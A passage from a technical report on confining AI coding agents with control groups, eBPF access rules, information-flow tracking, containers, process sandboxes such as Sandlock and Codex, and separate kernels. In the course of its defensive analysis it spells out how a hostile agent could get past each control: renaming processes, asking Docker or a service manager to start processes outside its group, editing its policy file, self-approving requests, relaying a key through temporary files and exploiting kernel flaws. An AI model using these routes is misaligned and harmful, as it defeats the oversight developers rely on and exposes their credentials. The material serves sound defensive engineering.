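| Control group | Not if the supervisor owns the group | Yes | A helper service works from a different group |

Guardian Shell, an open-source tool for launching coding agents, changed its method because of the first weakness. Its *Phase 3* design plan shows how a Python program can rename itself `systemd` in three lines of code. Earlier versions of the tool recognised agents by name, so they would have stopped monitoring the renamed process. Renaming a process does not change its control group.

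Process IDs are harder to fake, but the kernel reuses them, so they do not suit lasting rules. The supervisor also has to add every child process to its list before the child does anything.

A separate user ID for each agent identifies it about as well as a control group, and the two work well together.

A group rule can miss processes in subgroups if the program looks up only the group each process is in, because a process in `agent-1/tests` has a different group ID from one in `agent-1`. Guardian's plan looks up only the caller's own group in its map and lets unlisted groups through, apart from a fallback to process numbers and names. If a wrapper like AgentCgroup's creates a subgroup for each tool call, a program built this way could find no policy for the test suite and allow it to open the key. A program can cover subgroups by using functions listed in eBPF Docs that return the ID of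 a parent group or test whether a process is anywhere below a given group.

### Testing Guardian Shell's claims

Guardian Shell's *Secure your AI agents at the kernel level* advertises an "unspoofable" identity for each agent and "hardware-backed isolation". Its sample policy lets Claude Code use a project folder and `/tmp`, but denies it access to the folders that hold SSH keys and cloud credentials.

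The identity claim depends on the cgroup meeting the conditions for a governed one. According to Codebrahma's *Guardian Shell* documentation, the user starts the launcher with `sudo`. The launcher creates the cgroup, then drops to the user's own privileges before running the agent. It also sets a kernel flag that prevents programs such as `sudo` from giving the agent more privileges later. An agent launched this way should be unable to leave its cgroup or raise the group's limits.

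However, the agent still has the developer's user ID. If it can reach the user's service manager or Docker's socket, it can ask either one to start a process in another group. That process does not carry the agent's identity, because its group ID, though genuine, identifies only the group it runs in.

The supervisor's policy file also needs protection. Codebrahma tells users to copy a sample policy into their working folder, edit it and start the supervisor with that file. The developer owns the file, so an agent with write access to the folder could loosen the rules for the next start. The recommended policy prevents this by denying access by default, as long as nobody adds the folder to the allowed paths.

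Guardian also has a local web dashboard where a person can edit policies and approve access requests. Codebrahma recommends an authentication token for production use. Without one, an agent that can connect to the dashboard might approve its own request.

Access can also last longer than the dashboard suggests. In the website's example, a person approves access to a file of secrets for 60 seconds. If the file-open hook is the only check, a process that opens the file in that time can keep reading it after the 60 seconds end.

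The hardware claim does not fit the design, because the six layers of defence that Codebrahma lists are all software features of the kernel or settings that the kernel applies. Guardian's other option, for agents that it cannot launch itself, identifies them by process name and only monitors them. Cleanup of leftover groups and a watchdog for the supervisor are still planned. The website states an overhead of less than 3% but does not describe any measurement of it.

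false-systems describes Syva more accurately, as software enforcement that a kernel exploit could bypass. Syva assigns control groups to zones and compares the caller's zone with that of the file or process it wants to use. Access between zones fails unless each zone lists the other in its policy.

Syva applies this rule to seven operations, including opening files, sending signals, attaching a debugger, moving a process to another group and connecting to a Unix socket, the type of local socket Docker uses. Putting the two example agents in separate zones would therefore stop one from killing the other, which resource limits do not prevent. Syva does not control `/proc`, a set of virtual files through which the kernel exposes information about running processes. false-systems warns that a process may be able to read another zone's memory there. `/proc` also exposes environment variables,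 so a process may be able to read the neighbouring agent's API key.

### Network and device rules attached to a group

Guardian's and Syva's programs run for every process on the machine and look up its group each time. A supervisor can instead attach a program to a group's folder, and the kernel then runs the program only for processes in that group or the groups below it.

Fomichev (2022), in *bpf*, proposed this form of attachment for LSM hooks. The kernel normally uses the group of the process making the request, but if the hook concerns a socket, it uses the socket's group. So if a service outside `agent-1` passes the agent an open socket, the kernel may apply the rules for the service's group instead of `agent-1`'s. Fomichev's version allowed only ten hooks of this type on the whole machine.

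LSM programs attached to a control group reverse the return values used on machine-wide hooks, so 0 refuses an operation and 1 allows it. Moving a program from a machine-wide hook to a group without changing these values reverses the program's decisions. Before starting the agent, the supervisor should test one operation that the rules allow and one that they refuse.

Linux has further program types for a group's network and device access:

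| Program | When the kernel runs it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Connection check | A process connects to an internet address | Refuse the connection |
| Message check | A process sends a UDP message, which needs no connection | Refuse the message |
| Packet filter | A packet enters or leaves the group | Drop the packet, but not change it |
| Device check | A process creates, reads or writes a device file | Refuse access |

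The connection and message checks have separate versions for IPv4 and IPv6, as eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SOCK_ADDR* explains. A supervisor that attaches only the IPv4 version leaves IPv6 open. A connection check also doesn't affect existing connections, but the packet filter in eBPF Docs' *Program type BPF_PROG_TYPE_CGROUP_SKB* does, because the kernel runs it on each packet.

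A tutorial on DEV Community lists another hook, for connections to Unix sockets. On the example machine, the supervisor could use it to block `agent-1` from connecting to Docker's socket while the developer continues to use Docker. This would prevent the request to a helper service, but is suitable only if the agent does not need Docker for its work.

Device checks replace a controller that existed only in the old version of control groups. Gushchin's *bpf, cgroup* added a program type that receives the device's type and numbers and the kind of access requested. For example, a supervisor could use this program type to deny an agent the webcam, even if the developer's account can open it.

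All these programs decide by address, device or direction. None of them can tell whether an outgoing message contains the key.

### Data that changes hands

If the agent's task does not require the key, the supervisor should refuse to open it. But some tasks need a sensitive file. Suppose the failing test checks that the project can load a private key, and the developer has pointed the test at the real one. The agent also needs the network to reach its model and download packages. Each permission is reasonable alone, but together they allow the agent to leak the key.

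Giving key access and network access to different processes does not prevent the key from leaking. The supervisor could put the tests in a group that may read the key but not use the network, and a download program in another group with the opposite permissions. The test process could then write the key to a temporary file that no rule covers. The download program could read that file and send its contents over the network without either process breaking its group's rules.

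Preventing this requires a rule that depends on what happened earlier. Developers already write such rules in plain language. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files that 64 popular software projects provide for coding agents and found 1,361 policies. About 16% depended on the order of events or the movement of data, and 81% of the projects had at least one policy of this kind. One such policy prohibited data in the `.env` settings file from reaching the network.

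### ContractWarden's three choices

ContractWarden enforces a rule of this kind in the kernel. A person first lists the *assets* to protect, which are files or folders. For each task, every asset gets one of three settings:

- `allow` adds no restriction.
- `deny` refuses to let the task open, create, shorten, rename or delete the asset.
- `no_egress` lets the task use the asset locally, but any process that has done so loses access to the network.

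A language model may suggest the settings, but a person has to confirm each one. The system rejects a contract that omits an asset, lists one twice or contains an unknown setting. A launch gate keeps the agent from running until the rules are in place.

Cui and colleagues give each process and each supported object, such as a file or pipe, a state with two parts:

S(x) = ⟨L, E⟩

L is a row of 64 bits that records which tasks have influenced x. E is a single bit, and a process whose E is 1 may not send data over the network. When information may have passed from one thing to another, the kernel combines their states:

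⟨L₁, E₁⟩ ⊔ ⟨L₂, E₂⟩ = ⟨L₁ ∨ L₂, E₁ ∨ E₂⟩

The symbol ∨ means "or", so the result is 1 if either bit was 1. A child process receives its parent's state. A file receives the state of a process that opens it for writing, and a process receives the state of a file it opens for reading. State also passes through pipes and supported Unix sockets. Because "or" never turns a 1 into a 0, a process cannot remove a restriction by running a different program or passing the data along. Removing the rule for an asset does not lift restrictions that live processes have already acquired.

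### The copied key, step by step

Suppose the developer has set the SSH key to `no_egress`. An injected instruction makes the agent start a separate upload program, which connects to an outside server before anyone has read the key. The test process then copies the key to a temporary file. The table shows the value of E after each step:

| Step | Test process | Temporary file | Upload program |
|---|---|---|---|
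| The upload program connects to the server | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The test process opens the key | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The test process opens the temporary file for writing | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The upload program opens the temporary file | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The upload program tries to send the contents | 1 | 1 | 1, and the kernel refuses |

The upload program isn't a child of the test process, so a restriction that passed only from parent to child would have missed it. A check only at connection time would also have failed, because the connection was harmless when the program opened it. ContractWarden therefore checks when a process creates a socket, when it connects and when it sends.

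The order of the file operations may also matter. In Cui and colleagues' list of hooks, regular files pick up restrictions when a process opens them. A hostile test could open the temporary file for writing, then read the key and write it to the already open file. If the kernel does not update the file's state during the write, the file stays unmarked and the upload succeeds. None of the published tests describes this order, so a test of it would be a useful addition.

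ContractWarden attaches its rules to processes and files, not to the control group. It uses the group to track the agent's descendants and removes the task's rules only when none remain. Files can stay marked after that. The system has 64 positions for tasks, and a new task that takes over an old position while those marks remain could be confused with the task that left them. Cui and colleagues have not yet built a safe way to reuse positions.

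Agent-Warden, an earlier system by much the same team, tracks data through files similarly but only records its movement. It updates its records after an operation has succeeded, which is too late to block it. It also marks a parent process when a marked child exits. ContractWarden does not, because an unnecessary restriction could cut a working program off from the network, whereas an unnecessary link in a log only wastes some of an investigator's time.

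### What the tests show

Cui and colleagues tested ContractWarden on 19 security properties, 30 times each, and all 570 runs passed. They judged each run by whether the system call failed and whether the forbidden effect occurred, not by log entries alone. Some tests passed data through files, pipes and sockets. Others reused a process ID or renamed a protected file. They also made the setup fail in six ways to confirm that the agent never started.

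The tests support the claim that the mechanism works on the paths its designers considered. The designers chose the properties from their own threat model, so the perfect score is weak evidence about paths they overlooked. One of the 19 covers a known limit, which is that protection for files in a folder reaches 31 levels down but not 32. Thirty passes are also a small sample for detecting problems that depend on timing. A test that failed at random in 9% of runs would still have about a 6% chance of passing all 30.

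ContractWarden slowed three file-access workloads by 12–13% in a virtual machine and by 36–62% on a physical machine. The added checks took up a larger share of the time on the physical machine because it did the same work much faster. Without monitoring, the test with unprotected files took 14.9 seconds in the virtual machine and 0.8 seconds on the physical one.

These workloads did almost nothing except open, read and close files, so an ordinary task should slow down much less. In a separate test on Linux 7.0, a million such operations took about 255 milliseconds longer with ContractWarden. At that rate, a test suite that opens 100,000 files would take about 26 milliseconds longer. Cui and colleagues have not yet measured real agent tasks, network traffic or several agents at once.

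In the separate test, loading ContractWarden made the work take 8–14% longer even when it was not tracking the measured process. Guardian's design plan puts the overhead for untracked processes at zero, which is unlikely for any program that the kernel runs each time a file opens.

### ActPlane

ActPlane, the closest alternative to ContractWarden, also attaches labels to processes and files and passes them along as data moves. The main difference is who writes the rules. In ContractWarden, a person confirms a setting for each asset, while in ActPlane, an agent can write rules in a small policy language.

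Zheng, Wu and colleagues chose this because most rules require knowledge of the project. The kernel cannot enforce "Run the tests before committing" until someone specifies the test command. In their study, 74% of the policies that a system could observe needed context from the project or the current task. One rule in their language terminates `git commit` unless the project's tests have passed since the source code last changed. ContractWarden cannot express rules about the order of commands.

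ActPlane separates the rules an agent writes from those a privileged process loads before the agent starts. The agent cannot weaken or remove the preloaded rules, but it can add restrictions for itself and its sub-agents. If an attacker controls the agent, the added restrictions may be worthless, but the preloaded rules still apply. Zero-trust isolation of a governed cgroup should therefore rely only on the preloaded rules.

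A rule can block an operation, kill the process afterwards, or only notify the agent. Killing the process does not undo the operation, so a rule that protects a key should block the operation instead.

Zheng and colleagues compared ActPlane with other controls on 190 recorded sequences of agent actions, of which 114 broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77% of the violations. Filters that examined only tool calls detected 34–40%, and they caught almost none of the violations hidden inside a harmless-looking script. Most of ActPlane's errors came from badly translated rules. After the translating agent saw the missed cases and revised its rules once, detection rose to 95%.

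When ActPlane explained the broken rule to the agent, the agent complied after 98% of detections, compared with only 31% when it received a plain refusal. ContractWarden returns only the standard error code. That is enough to stop a leak, but an agent that does not understand the refusal may waste time looking for a way around it.

In a second evaluation, a separate agent read the descriptions of 361 workplace tasks and wrote protective rules before each task began. Without ActPlane, the tested agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane prevented the unsafe behavior in 78 of these, or 74%. It also intervened in 16% of the tasks that had been safe without it. The 28 missed cases included harmful chat messages, harmful file contents and changes made inside another service, such as a database. These changes are another example of an agent acting through a request to a helper service.

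The two teams' overhead figures for ActPlane are broadly consistent once the difference in workloads is taken into account. Zheng and colleagues report that ActPlane slowed a replay of agent actions by 1.9% and large software builds by up to 8.4%. Cui and colleagues, who measured almost nothing except file access, found overheads of 33–61% in their virtual machine and 137–179% on their physical machine, roughly two to five times those of ContractWarden. Zheng and colleagues also found a large slowdown when they measured file access alone, where one rule raised the time to open a file from 0.58 to 1.24 microseconds, an increase of 114%. The lower figures, from the replay and the builds, are a better guide to what a developer would notice.

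Cui and colleagues also tested ActPlane once on each of their 19 properties. It passed nine, failed three and partly met four, and the remaining three were unsupported or worked differently. One important gap was that ActPlane didn't check when a process sent data, so in the example above it would probably have let the upload program use the connection it had opened earlier. The comparison favours ContractWarden, since Cui and colleagues wrote the list, and they acknowledge that it omits many of ActPlane's features. All the evidence for both systems comes from people who built one of them.

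### What tracking misses and what it blocks by mistake

ContractWarden protects only declared assets. If the developer lists the `.ssh` folder but forgets a backup that contains the same key, an agent can read and send the backup. A person may also confirm `allow` for an asset that needs a stricter setting. Cui and colleagues have not studied how well people make these choices or how quickly they tire of making them. A sensible default would be to `deny` access to every credentials folder except for tasks that need it.

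Even a complete list leaves some routes uncovered, because the system does not track every way in which processes can exchange data.

Over-restriction may be the larger problem in daily use. An agent program usually reads a test's output through a pipe. If the test has opened a `no_egress` file, the published rules pass the restriction through the pipe to the agent program, which then cannot contact a model on a remote server. This is correct, because the output may contain the key and the next prompt would send it to the model provider, but it also ends the session. A developer could avoid this by using a local model that needs no network connection, or by using a dummy key in the test.

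The restriction could also spread to programs that several people or agents share. If a restricted process queries a shared database through a Unix socket, the database becomes restricted too and may lose its own network access. A hostile agent could do this on purpose. The database would stay restricted until someone restarted it, and perhaps longer if its files were also marked.

Both systems need a trusted way to lift restrictions. ContractWarden has none yet. In ActPlane, whoever wrote a rule can clear its labels. Zheng and colleagues also suggest starting a fresh subprocess to clear accumulated labels, which is hard to reconcile with their rule that child processes inherit them. Lifting restrictions safely would need a program outside the agent, such as one that checks a test report for key material and writes a clean copy.

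Like any other kernel rule, these marks cannot stop an agent that uses a kernel flaw to take control of the kernel. Such an agent could clear the mark on the upload program and send the key over the connection that is still open.

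## Containers and process sandboxes

eBPF access rules require administrator rights and a supervisor that someone has to write and maintain. Developers more often isolate an agent with a container or a process sandbox. A container gives the agent's processes their own view of the machine, while a process sandbox leaves them in the developer's environment and restricts what they can do there. Either can be combined with a control group, and a container normally includes one.

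### The parts of a container

A program such as Docker creates a container by combining separate Linux kernel features and starting a process under all of them. The kernel itself has no single container object. The container's files come from an *image*, a packaged set of folders with the programs the container needs.

*Namespaces* restrict what the processes can see, and control groups restrict what they can consume. Capabilities, seccomp and security modules restrict what the processes can ask the kernel to do. For the agent that is fixing a test, the parts could work as follows:

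| Part | What it controls | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mount namespace | Visible files and folders | It sees the project folder but no `.ssh` folder |
| Process ID namespace | Visible processes | It cannot find or signal the second agent |
| Network namespace | Network interfaces and addresses | It cannot reach the database through the machine's local address |
| User namespace | The meaning of user IDs | An administrator inside is an ordinary user outside |
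| Control group | Memory, processor time and number of processes | It cannot use more than 4 GB |
| Capabilities | Individual administrator powers | It cannot change the machine's network settings |
| Seccomp | Available system calls | It cannot load code into the kernel |
| Security module | Operations on particular files and other objects | The kernel can refuse access even to a visible file |

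Mount namespaces appeared in 2002, and kernel developers added the other types over the next 18 years. User namespaces, complete since 2013, let users create containers without administrator rights. Inside such a container, a process can have user ID 0, the administrator's ID, while the kernel treats it as an unprivileged user on the host. Docker's traditional setup does not use a user namespace, so the container's other protections have to restrict a process with ID 0.

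Container runtimes restrict processes partly through *capabilities*, which divide the administrator's power into separate permissions. Docker withholds most of them by default. Runtimes also use *seccomp*, a filter that the kernel runs before each system call. A container's filter typically blocks calls that ordinary programs rarely need, which leaves less kernel code for an attacker to probe.

A control group is therefore normally part of a container rather than an alternative to one. The container's group still needs limits, which the containers in Zheng and colleagues' recordings did not have.

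### The same agent in a group and in a container

Suppose the supervisor first runs the agent in `agent-1` under the developer's user ID, with resource limits but no access rules. It then runs the same agent with the same limits in a container that shares only the project folder with the host.

The memory spike ends the same way in both cases because the same kernel mechanism handles it. In both arrangements, the supervisor can also stop the surviving test server. It can write to `cgroup.kill`, or it can end the first process in the container's process ID namespace, after which the kernel kills every other process in that namespace.

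Pytest can open the copied key and send it away when it runs in the bare control group, but not in the container, where the key's path doesn't exist. The container also hides the second agent, so the first can neither stop it with a signal nor read the API key in its environment variables. If a test needs the developer's database, someone has to connect the container to it. Both arrangements share the host's kernel, so neither can contain an agent that takes over the kernel.

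A shared folder can undo this separation. If the developer shares the whole home folder, the SSH key is back inside the container. Making the folder read-only stops the agent from changing the files but not from copying them. Sharing only the project folder still gives the agent a way out of the container, because it can change a build script that the developer later runs outside.

Sharing Docker's control socket with the container is worse, because it makes the request to a helper service possible again, whatever the container's settings. Docker's privileged mode also removes most of the protection, because it restores the withheld capabilities and gives the container access to the host's devices.

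Some projects build and run containers in their tests. Docker's sandbox supports this by running a private copy of the Docker service for each agent in a small virtual machine. The agent can use Docker there without access to the host's containers or control over the developer's installation. Each sandbox stores its own images, which takes more disk space than sharing them.

### Restricting a process in place

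A process sandbox needs no image. It usually relies on *Landlock*, a Linux security module that lets an ordinary process restrict itself, together with seccomp. To run pytest in such a sandbox, a launcher works through these steps:

1. It starts a child process, which is still running the launcher's trusted code.
2. The child lists the operations that Landlock should control, such as reading files, writing files and connecting over TCP. The kernel will refuse these operations unless a rule allows them.
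3. It adds rules that allow reading system libraries, and reading and writing the project folder.
4. It sets the kernel flag that prevents programs such as `sudo` from giving it more privileges.
5. It applies the Landlock rules to itself. It can add stricter ones later but cannot remove these.
6. It installs a seccomp filter.
7. It loads pytest, which keeps the restrictions and passes them to every process it starts.

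When pytest tries to open the SSH key, the kernel returns "Permission denied" because no Landlock rule allows access to the `.ssh` folder. The developer's text editor can still open the key because it never applied these rules to itself.

A seccomp filter checks a system call's number and raw arguments. When a process tries to open a file, one argument is the memory address of the path, and the filter cannot read the path stored there. It can block the whole call but cannot distinguish the key from the test file. Landlock can make that distinction, but it has no rule for some calls that seccomp can block, such as loading a kernel module.

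A seccomp filter can also pause a system call and pass it to a supervisor process, a feature called *user notification*. The supervisor can then decide based on what the program is trying to do at that moment. However, if the supervisor reads an argument from the program's memory, approves it and lets the original call continue, the kernel reads the argument again and may act on a value the supervisor didn't approve, because another thread could have replaced it in between.

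### Sandlock's rules and reversible changes

*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines these mechanisms in an open-source sandbox for agents on developers' machines. Unlike AgentCgroup, which Zheng also worked on, Sandlock does not use control groups. It is about 7,000 lines of Rust and does not require administrator rights, namespaces or images.

Sandlock enforces a rule in the kernel if the decision can be made before the program starts. Landlock restricts access to folders, TCP ports, signals and some local sockets, and seccomp blocks forbidden system calls. The supervisor makes only the decisions that depend on the running program. If neither the kernel nor the supervisor can enforce a rule reliably, Sandlock refuses the operation. It also refuses to start on kernels older than Linux 6.12, because they lack some of the Landlock features it needs.

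When a program tries to connect to a host, the supervisor avoids the risk of a changed argument by copying the requested address and checking the copy. It then uses that copy to make the connection itself, through a duplicate of the program's socket. If a thread later changes the original address, the connection is unaffected.

An application can also tighten the rules while a program is running. Installing packages requires network access, for example, but running the tests afterward may not. The application can register a function that Sandlock calls when the test runner starts, and that function can withdraw network access. Wang and Zheng warn against relying on the command's name to stop an attack, since hostile code can rename a tool. The name is only a signal to tighten rules that the kernel or the supervisor enforces.

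File changes are reversible. When a command writes to a file, the supervisor redirects the write to a separate folder, and later reads in the sandbox return the changed version. At the end, the application can merge the changes into the project, discard them or keep them for inspection. A developer could let an agent rewrite 20 files, then review the result before any of the originals change. Another method uses BranchFS, a special file system that can also limit the disk space the changes use, which a control group cannot do. Neither method can undo a request sent to an outside server.

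Finally, Sandlock can divide a task into stages, each with its own rules, and connect them with pipes. One stage might read private data without network access, while another uses the network but cannot open the data. This blocks the transfer through a temporary file described earlier, provided the stages share no writable folder. The pipe can still carry the key, however, because Sandlock limits what each stage can access but does not examine what the stages send each other.

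Wang and Zheng trust the program that embeds the sandbox, and that program may be the agent itself. Unless a separate launcher sets the rules, this falls short of the zero-trust principle that enforcement belongs outside the agent. The supervisor normally shares the agent's user ID, but Landlock can still protect it by preventing sandboxed processes from sending signals, including stop signals, to processes outside the sandbox.

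### What the 5 milliseconds measure

On a machine with a laptop-class processor and 8 GB of memory, a trivial command took a median of about 6 milliseconds to start under Sandlock over 20 runs, about 5 milliseconds longer than without it. Docker took about 44 times as long as Sandlock, or roughly a quarter of a second.

The difference in startup time matters most if every command gets a new sandbox. For 300 commands, Sandlock would add about 1.5 seconds, while starting a new Docker container each time would take about 79 seconds. A developer can instead start one container and run all 300 commands in it, but the commands then share one set of permissions.

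Redis, a fast database, handled about 75,000 write requests a second both with and without Sandlock. In Docker it reached about 76% of the unrestricted speed. Docker matched the unrestricted speed in a simpler network test, so the Redis slowdown may reflect how requests reached the container and should not be treated as general container overhead. In the simpler test, Sandlock's supervisor checked every message, which raised the round trip from 20 to 55 microseconds. That added delay is negligible for an agent that waits half a second for a model.

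The Redis test used Sandlock's default kernel rules. Wang and Zheng report no measurement of reversible writes under load. The default method for reversible writes sends each intercepted file operation through the supervisor, so a test suite that opens thousands of files could slow down much more than Redis did.

Sandlock passed all ten functional checks in the paper, which covered files, network destinations, separate stages and two resource limits. Pytest, Node and two other common build tools also ran unmodified in Sandlock once they had access to temporary folders. None of the ten checks involved a request to a helper service. The Landlock rule for local sockets described in the paper covers *abstract* sockets, which have no path in the file system. Docker's socket has a path, so anyone who relies on Sandlock should test that connection separately.

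### Limits and killing without a control group

Without a control group, Sandlock's supervisor has to do the counting:

| Resource | How Sandlock limits it | How a control group differs |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Adds up the address space that programs request and kills a process that exceeds the limit | Counts memory in use, including cached files and some kernel data |
| Processes | Counts requests to create a process, but not a thread | Counts threads too |
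| Processor time | Repeatedly pauses and resumes the child's process group | Gives all processes in the group a shared quota |

Address space is a poor measure of memory use. Some language runtimes reserve far more than they use, so a 4 GB limit could kill a program that uses only 1 GB. The count also misses some growth, such as growth in a program's main stack.

Shells use a *process group*, which is different from a control group, to send a signal to several processes at once. A process can normally leave its group by starting a new session, as background programs often do. A test server that did this would no longer receive the pause signals. Pausing also limits only the share of time a program runs, not the number of processors it uses while running, so a program with eight busy threads that runs half the time still uses an average of four processors.

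Wang and Zheng consider these limits sufficient for accidental overuse by faulty programs and acknowledge that control groups are stronger against a hostile one.

They describe no equivalent of `cgroup.kill`. The supervisor sees every request to create a process, so it could block new processes while killing the ones it knows about, which would keep them from multiplying during cleanup. But if the supervisor crashes, it loses its list of processes, whereas the kernel keeps a control group's membership until the last process ends.

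The simplest remedy is to run Sandlock inside a governed cgroup. The group provides the memory limit and the kill command, and Sandlock provides the file and network rules. Sandlock alone needs no administrator, but this setup needs one, only to create the group.

### What the Codex sandbox allows

OpenAI's Codex is the most fully documented process sandbox in a widely used coding agent. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox*, published in November 2026, explains three defaults for commands in a project kept in Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code:

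- *Writes* work inside the project folder, so the agent can edit code without asking each time. The `.git` and `.codex` folders inside it are read-only, because Git can run scripts from the first and Codex reads settings from the second.
- *Reads* work almost anywhere the user has access. Compilers and build tools depend on libraries and settings outside the project, and many ordinary tasks would fail without them. The cost is that files containing API keys may be readable.
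- *Network access* is off. This stops a command from uploading what it has read, but it also stops package downloads.

With these defaults, the test process can read the SSH key but cannot send it directly to an outside server. If the process prints the key, it still reaches the model provider in the next prompt.

The protection weakens when the developer turns on the network to install a package, because the key is still readable. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that can fix this with a `deny` rule for `~/.ssh` and a list of approved domains. The more specific rule takes precedence, so the key stays unreadable even in a profile that allows reading the rest of the home folder.

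OpenAI also gives an example of harm the sandbox does not prevent. Many projects keep a copy of Prettier, a code formatter, in a folder called `node_modules`, and the agent can insert malicious code into that copy. Git often ignores the folder, so the change may not appear in its list of modified files. If the developer's editor runs Prettier on every save, the malicious code runs outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions.

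The sandbox rules permitted every command here. The harm came when a trusted program later executed a file that one of those commands had written, as can happen with a build script in a container's shared folder. OpenAI relies on the model's training to reduce this risk. Sandlock allows review of every changed file before merging, which could also reveal the change, but reviewers may skip a folder with thousands of files. Making `node_modules` read-only after installation would be more reliable.

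OpenAI chose not to use a container on developers' laptops because developers constantly change their setups, and reproducing them in an image takes work. Some tasks also depend on programs that run on the host. The cloud version of Codex does run in containers on OpenAI's own servers, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. There is no personal environment to preserve there, and Codex removes stored secrets before the agent starts work.

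### How Codex enforces the limits

*OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, late 2025) described a Linux version of the Codex sandbox built on Landlock and seccomp. In *Sandbox*, OpenAI now tells Linux users to install *bubblewrap*, a small program that creates sandboxes from namespaces. Codex therefore uses some of the same kernel features as a container, but it works with the developer's own files instead of an image.

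Setup may still require an administrator, as installing bubblewrap normally does. Codex bundles a substitute, but it works only if ordinary users can create user namespaces, which some Linux distributions restrict. OpenAI gives a command that lifts this restriction, but it does so for every program on the machine, so installing the distribution's bubblewrap package is the narrower change.

The Windows version of the Codex sandbox shows why sandboxed processes need to be reliably identifiable. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, Wiesen describes a first design that needed no administrator rights. It tried to block network access by changing settings that tools such as Git normally follow, but any program could ignore them. Windows Firewall could not single out the sandboxed commands either, because a rule for Python would have affected all the user's Python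 programs. OpenAI eventually created separate user accounts for the sandbox and attached firewall rules to one of them. On Linux, a control group can identify the sandboxed processes without a new account.

Neither version is described as limiting memory or processor time. Wiesen set out to restrict file writes and network access. The permission profile settings that OpenAI lists also control files and the network, including local sockets, but not memory, processor time or the number of processes. The memory spike could therefore still bring down the developer's database. Starting Codex inside a control group with a memory limit would prevent this without changing its file rules.

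The profiles restrict requests to helper services by requiring an explicit exception for local sockets. OpenAI reserves this exception for integrations such as Docker. Granting it gives a sandboxed process the same route to a helper service that a shared control socket gives a process in a container.

Codex can also run commands outside the sandbox. Users can write a rule that allows any command with a given prefix, and every process that such a command starts is also unrestricted. A broad rule for a test runner would give project code the developer's full permissions.

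### Which boundaries NVIDIA puts first

NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which tests the company's AI systems by attacking them, divides its advice into required and recommended controls. Its three requirements resemble the Codex defaults:

1. *Block network connections except to approved destinations.* This prevents data theft and stops an attacker from controlling the machine remotely.
2. *Block writes outside the project.* A shell's startup file, for example, runs automatically the next time the developer opens a terminal. Changing Git's settings can redirect data to an attacker.
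3. *Block writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are.* These files can contain commands that run outside the sandbox, and a poisoned copy in a shared project affects everyone who downloads it.

NVIDIA would not let the agent change configuration files, even with the user's approval. The user has to edit them by hand.

The recommended controls begin with blocking reads outside the project. Codex allows such reads by default, so the two organisations differ on how much inconvenience this protection is worth. NVIDIA accepts exceptions for particular files, including an SSH key that a task needs. The other five recommendations are to:

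- sandbox the whole development environment, preferably under its own user ID
- give the sandbox a separate kernel
- ask for approval every time an action would break an isolation rule
- supply secrets without exposing them to the agent
- clear out old sandboxes before code and secrets accumulate in them.

A standing Codex rule that lets certain commands run outside the sandbox conflicts with the advice on approval, because one decision covers many later actions. Anthropic offers two sandboxing options for Claude Code. The narrower one covers shell commands and their child processes. The wider one covers the entire program, including its file tools, tool servers and *hooks* (commands that run automatically at certain events).

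None of the nine controls limits memory or processor time. That makes sense for a list about prompt injection, but anyone who follows the list on a shared machine also needs resource limits.

### Choosing between them

A process sandbox is usually the easiest option for a developer working alone because existing tools keep working. A container suits projects that already have an image or whose developers are willing to build one. A governed cgroup is most useful around a sandbox or container when several agents share a machine or a supervisor must be able to stop everything an agent started. The table describes each mechanism on its own, except that the container includes its usual control group.

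| | Container | Process sandbox | Governed cgroup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Shows only the image and shared folders | Applies rules to the developer's existing files | No restriction without added access rules |
| Network | Separate interfaces, with filtering if someone configures it | Blocks it or allows chosen destinations, depending on the product | No restriction without added access rules |
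| Memory and processor time | Limited if someone sets the values | Absent from Codex's profiles; approximate in Sandlock | Limited for all the agent's processes together |
| Killing all processes | Yes | Depends on the product | Yes |
| Who can set it up | An administrator, or an ordinary user on a machine prepared for it | Often an ordinary user, sometimes after an administrator installs a component | An administrator or a service with delegated control |
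| Start-up cost | About a quarter of a second for Docker in Wang and Zheng's test | About 5 milliseconds for Sandlock in the same test | A few file operations to create the group and set its limits |
| Continuing cost | Maintaining an image that matches the project | Adjusting rules when a tool needs another folder or destination | Maintaining the supervisor and choosing suitable limits |
| Common mistake | Sharing the home folder or Docker's control socket | Leaving secrets readable after turning on the network | Assuming that resource limits protect files |

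## Separate kernels and virtual machines

Containers, process sandboxes and governed cgroups all run the agent on the host's kernel. gVisor and virtual machines give the agent a separate kernel, but they run slower and use more memory.

### The shared-kernel argument

Written out in steps, the argument for a separate kernel is:

1. Control groups, containers and kernel access rules all depend on one kernel.
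2. A serious flaw in that kernel can defeat them together.
3. Such flaws keep appearing, and AI models are getting better at finding them.
4. Code that may be hostile therefore needs another boundary.

Step 1 describes how Linux works, and it applies to Landlock and seccomp too. Step 2 is easiest to see with a common kind of flaw that lets an ordinary process gain administrator rights on the host. With those rights, an agent in `agent-1` could write `max` to its own memory limit, remove the eBPF program that protects the SSH key and stop the supervisor.

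An agent can exploit a kernel flaw only if it can reach the faulty code. A seccomp filter may block the system call that the attack needs, or the machine may not have the faulty module. Adding kernel mechanisms therefore reduces the number of flaws the agent can reach, but a single reachable flaw can still disable the whole stack.

### Kernel flaws in 2026

The best-documented case of the year is Copy Fail, a flaw that The Hacker News (2026) describes as nine years old. It lets an ordinary user of a Linux machine become its administrator. On 30 April, Google Cloud warned that it could also allow escape from a container (*Security bulletins*, 2026). Google did not yet have patched versions of GKE, its service for running containers with Kubernetes. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security issued an alert the same day (*Vulnerability Affecting Linux*, 2026). On 1 May, the US cyber security agency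 CISA added Copy Fail to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit (Coopersmith, *CVE-2026-31431*, 2026).

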